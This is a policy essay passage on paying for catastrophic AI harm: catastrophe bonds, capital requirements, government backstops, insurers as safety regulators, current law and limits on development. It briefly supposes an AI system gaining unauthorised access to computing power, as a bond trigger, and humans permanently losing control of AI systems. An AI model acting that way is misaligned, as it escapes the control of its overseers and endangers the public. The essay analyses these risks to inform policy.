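AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes how this could work for developers. A separate company would hold investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon. The essay assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that figure to compensate investors for the uncertainty, for a coupon of 10% to 14%. Five developers each paying $10 million a year would support $350 million to $500 million of cover.

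The 2% is a guess, and the amount of cover depends heavily on it. The next table uses the same formula, with a reward of five times the expected loss.

| Expected loss per year | Yearly coupon | Cover for $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | $8.3 billion |
| 2% | 12% | $417 million |
| 10% | 60% | $83 million |

Investors would also need to know exactly when they lose their money. The payout could depend on courts awarding damages, but victims might wait years. It could instead depend on something measurable, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of computing power. That would be quicker, but the bond might pay when little harm had occurred or fail to pay after a real disaster. A third possibility is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass a set total. Nobody would then need to prove which developer was responsible, but all developers would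 bear the cost of a careless one's accidents.

AI Frontiers suggests poor demand for the bonds would be a sign that AI is more dangerous than developers assume. But investors might also avoid the bonds because they distrust how the bonds define a disaster, or because an AI catastrophe would probably hurt their technology shares at the same time.

The proposal would charge developers more if independent assessors rated their safety practices poorly. The higher charge could influence a small company, but a $10 million payment is only about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Even if a bad rating doubled the payment, it would have little effect on a large developer.

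### Minimum capital and government backstops

Governments could require each developer to hold capital to compensate possible victims, as they require banks to hold capital against losses. For example, a developer might have to keep $50 billion in safe assets that its suppliers and other creditors could not claim. A regulator would have to estimate how much harm the developer could cause, but it could base the requirement on a scenario without estimating how likely that scenario is.

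This would be an expensive way to compensate people. If capital costs 8% a year, holding $50 billion would cost the developer $4 billion annually. If the money were only for compensation, that would be worthwhile only if the annual chance of needing all of it exceeded 8%. An insurer can provide the same cover more cheaply because its capital also supports policies against unrelated events. A minimum capital requirement is easier to justify as an incentive, because a developer with $50 billion of its own money at stake has more reason to prevent accidents. But the requirement would also keep out smaller developers, including some that might be safer.

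After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the US government created a backstop for terrorism insurance. An insurer pays its own losses up to 20% of its relevant yearly premiums, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $5 billion of relevant premiums that lost $6 billion would pay $2 billion, and the government would pay $4 billion. The programme covers at most $100 billion of losses a year across the industry. The version that Congress passed in 2019 runs until the end of 2027. It applies only to acts that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, so it would not cover an AI accident.

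CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop for AI, modelled on Price-Anderson, and introduce it in stages. Congress could promise the money without agreeing on a probability, as it did for terrorism. But if the government charged nothing for that promise, it would give developers and their insurers a subsidy of unknown size. A promise to pay $100 billion after a disaster is worth $100 million a year if the annual chance is 0.1%, and $5 billion a year if it is 5%.

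A company that expects the government to rescue it may also take more risks, which economists call "charity hazard". The government could reduce this hazard by recovering from developers afterwards whatever they could pay. But it may end up paying even without a formal promise, since few governments would refuse all help to the victims of a national disaster. A law that sets out in advance who pays would at least let the government charge for that protection.

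### Would insurers make developers safer?

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found evidence of it in American traffic data from 1970 to 1998, when many states were making car insurance compulsory. Traffic deaths rose as more drivers became insured.

But insurers also have reasons to prevent accidents. American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash tests have influenced how manufacturers design cars.

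If cover is compulsory, insurers can stop an activity by refusing to cover it. CSIS gives the example of sanctions in 2012 that denied insurance to tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports required that insurance, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Insurers of frontier AI could have similar power if cover were compulsory, although governments made the decision to use it against Iran.

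The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers generally regulate their customers well. According to Trout's summary of the sceptics' evidence, insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business, failed to cooperate with one another, and encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Cyber insurers' limited success in improving security supports this view.

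In a later article, Trout acknowledges that insurers often fail, but expects them to do the most good where other pressures on a company are weak, for example because the company could not pay for a disaster, is racing its competitors, or has overconfident founders. Trout also expects insurers to help more with accidents that harm bystanders than with faulty products, since customers can punish a company for faulty products by leaving. Both conditions apply quite well to frontier AI.

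Insurers also need the means to act on their concerns. A single insurer with compulsory customers would have no rivals to compete with on price or to benefit for free from the safety research it paid for. Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, and expects a broad requirement covering everyday losses to do less good. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in AI insurance but did not pay for the research.

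Nuclear power provides the best precedent. A pool of insurers covers American operators' liability to the public and sends engineers to inspect their plants. Another insurer, a mutual owned by the operators, requires them to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which conducts its own inspections. When one company ignored the institute, it took its warnings to the company's board and the government regulator, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But the operators also faced a strong regulator and a public ready to turn against the whole industry, so it's hard to know how much difference insurance made.

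The effect of compulsory insurance on an AI developer would depend on how dangerous it already thought its models were. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of a $5 trillion disaster, which the insurer puts at 1% a year. On that estimate, the safeguard would be worth $25 billion a year to society and would cut the fair premium for $200 billion of cover by $1 billion. Without insurance, a developer worth $500 billion that put the chance of disaster at only 0.01% would have valued the safeguard at $25 million, so the lower premium would give it a much stronger reason to act. But a developer of the same size that agreed with the insurer would already have valued the safeguard at $2.5 billion, and might become less careful if insurance covered all its liability.

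Compulsory insurance can correct a developer's optimism if the insurer is less optimistic. It does much less to close the gap between what the developer could lose and what everyone else could lose.

If insurers refused to pay for accidents caused by gross negligence, developers would have a reason to be careful, but victims would be left with nothing. The law could require the insurer to pay victims first and then recover what it could from the developer.

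### What the law requires now

People harmed by AI in the United States can already sue under ordinary liability law, but they may have to prove that the developer was careless or that its product was defective. Massachusetts Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Easier lawsuits would make developers pay for more accidents, but could not recover more money than a developer has.

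California's SB 53 does not compensate victims or require insurance. A revised European Union directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people will not have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive does not cover losses to businesses, so it would not help the 4,000 firms with the corrupted coding assistant, and it does not require developers to carry insurance. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people sue over harm from AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

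China's government recently announced measures to make AI insurance for businesses cheaper and easier to buy, according to CSIS. The measures are mainly meant to speed up the use of AI, whereas Trout wants compulsory insurance to make developers more careful.

### Losses that money cannot reach

After human extinction, nobody could pay or receive compensation under any of these schemes. If people permanently lost control of AI systems, any survivors might still hold valid insurance policies, but there might be no court that could enforce them against the people or AI systems that held the wealth.

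A widespread economic collapse would leave many people with claims but destroy much of the money set aside to pay them. Suppose an insurer holds $10 billion of investments, expects to pay $4 billion in claims, and has the other $6 billion as capital. If an AI disaster cuts the value of its investments by 40%, its capital falls to $2 billion before it has paid any extra claims. Its reinsurers would suffer the same fall. Government bonds would be safer, but their value depends on people continuing to work and pay taxes. A government can create money to pay claims, but this does not produce the food, electricity or medical care that people would need to buy with it.

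Liability and insurance could still make such disasters less likely by making developers more careful, but they cannot limit how bad the disasters would be. An insurer can rewrite its policies to reduce its exposure to a failed coding assistant, but rewriting contracts does not reduce humanity's exposure to a system that could kill everyone. People can reduce that exposure only by limiting what developers build, what abilities their models have, or who can use them.

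### Should governments limit AI development itself?

Anthropic has delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). But a company can reverse limits it sets for itself, and its competitors may carry on. Anthropic told investors that delaying or withholding models could harm its competitive position.

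A limit also delays the benefits of AI. Suppose a one-year delay would postpone medical advances that save 5 million lives a year. If only people now alive count, the delay is worth it when it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 5 million divided by 8 billion, or about 0.06 percentage points.

| Estimated chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Share of the risk that the delay must remove |
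|---|---|
| 3% (median AI expert, 2022) | 2% |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster, 2022) | 16% |
| 0.0001% (a very low individual estimate) | More than all of it |

The superforecasters and experts could both support a one-year delay if they thought developers would use the time well. Someone with the lowest estimate of the risk could not support it, even if it made AI perfectly safe. People who also count future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk, while those who expect greater benefits from AI would require a larger one. As with Weitzman's dismal theorem, whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on quantities that nobody can measure.

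The best argument for limits is that governments can lift them later but cannot undo an extinction. A government that stops a dangerous training run for a year loses a year of benefits, which is far less than it may lose by wrongly allowing the run. Governments accepted this reasoning after eradicating smallpox, when they agreed to keep the live virus in only two laboratories without first settling how likely it was to escape from a third. That limit did little harm because few people needed the virus, but limits on frontier AI would affect some of the world's most valuable companies and perhaps the treatment of many diseases.

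Opponents can also point out that a limit in one country may give the lead to less careful developers elsewhere. Officials would need the power to inspect private companies and stop their work, and they could misuse that power or set the limit at the wrong level. These objections are strongest against a permanent, general limit. They are weaker against a temporary limit that applies only to models with dangerous abilities, but that kind of limit relies on tests that can miss those abilities.

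Anthropic told California's governor that officials should be able to ask courts to block risky models (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI*). The company has also circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government block only models that threaten more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, 2026, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*). In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

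Like the similar figures in SB 53, these set a level of harm but not a probability. Almost any powerful model has some chance of contributing to 50 deaths. If one expert put the chance at 0.01% and another at 10%, a judge would still have to decide whether the model was enough of a threat to block.
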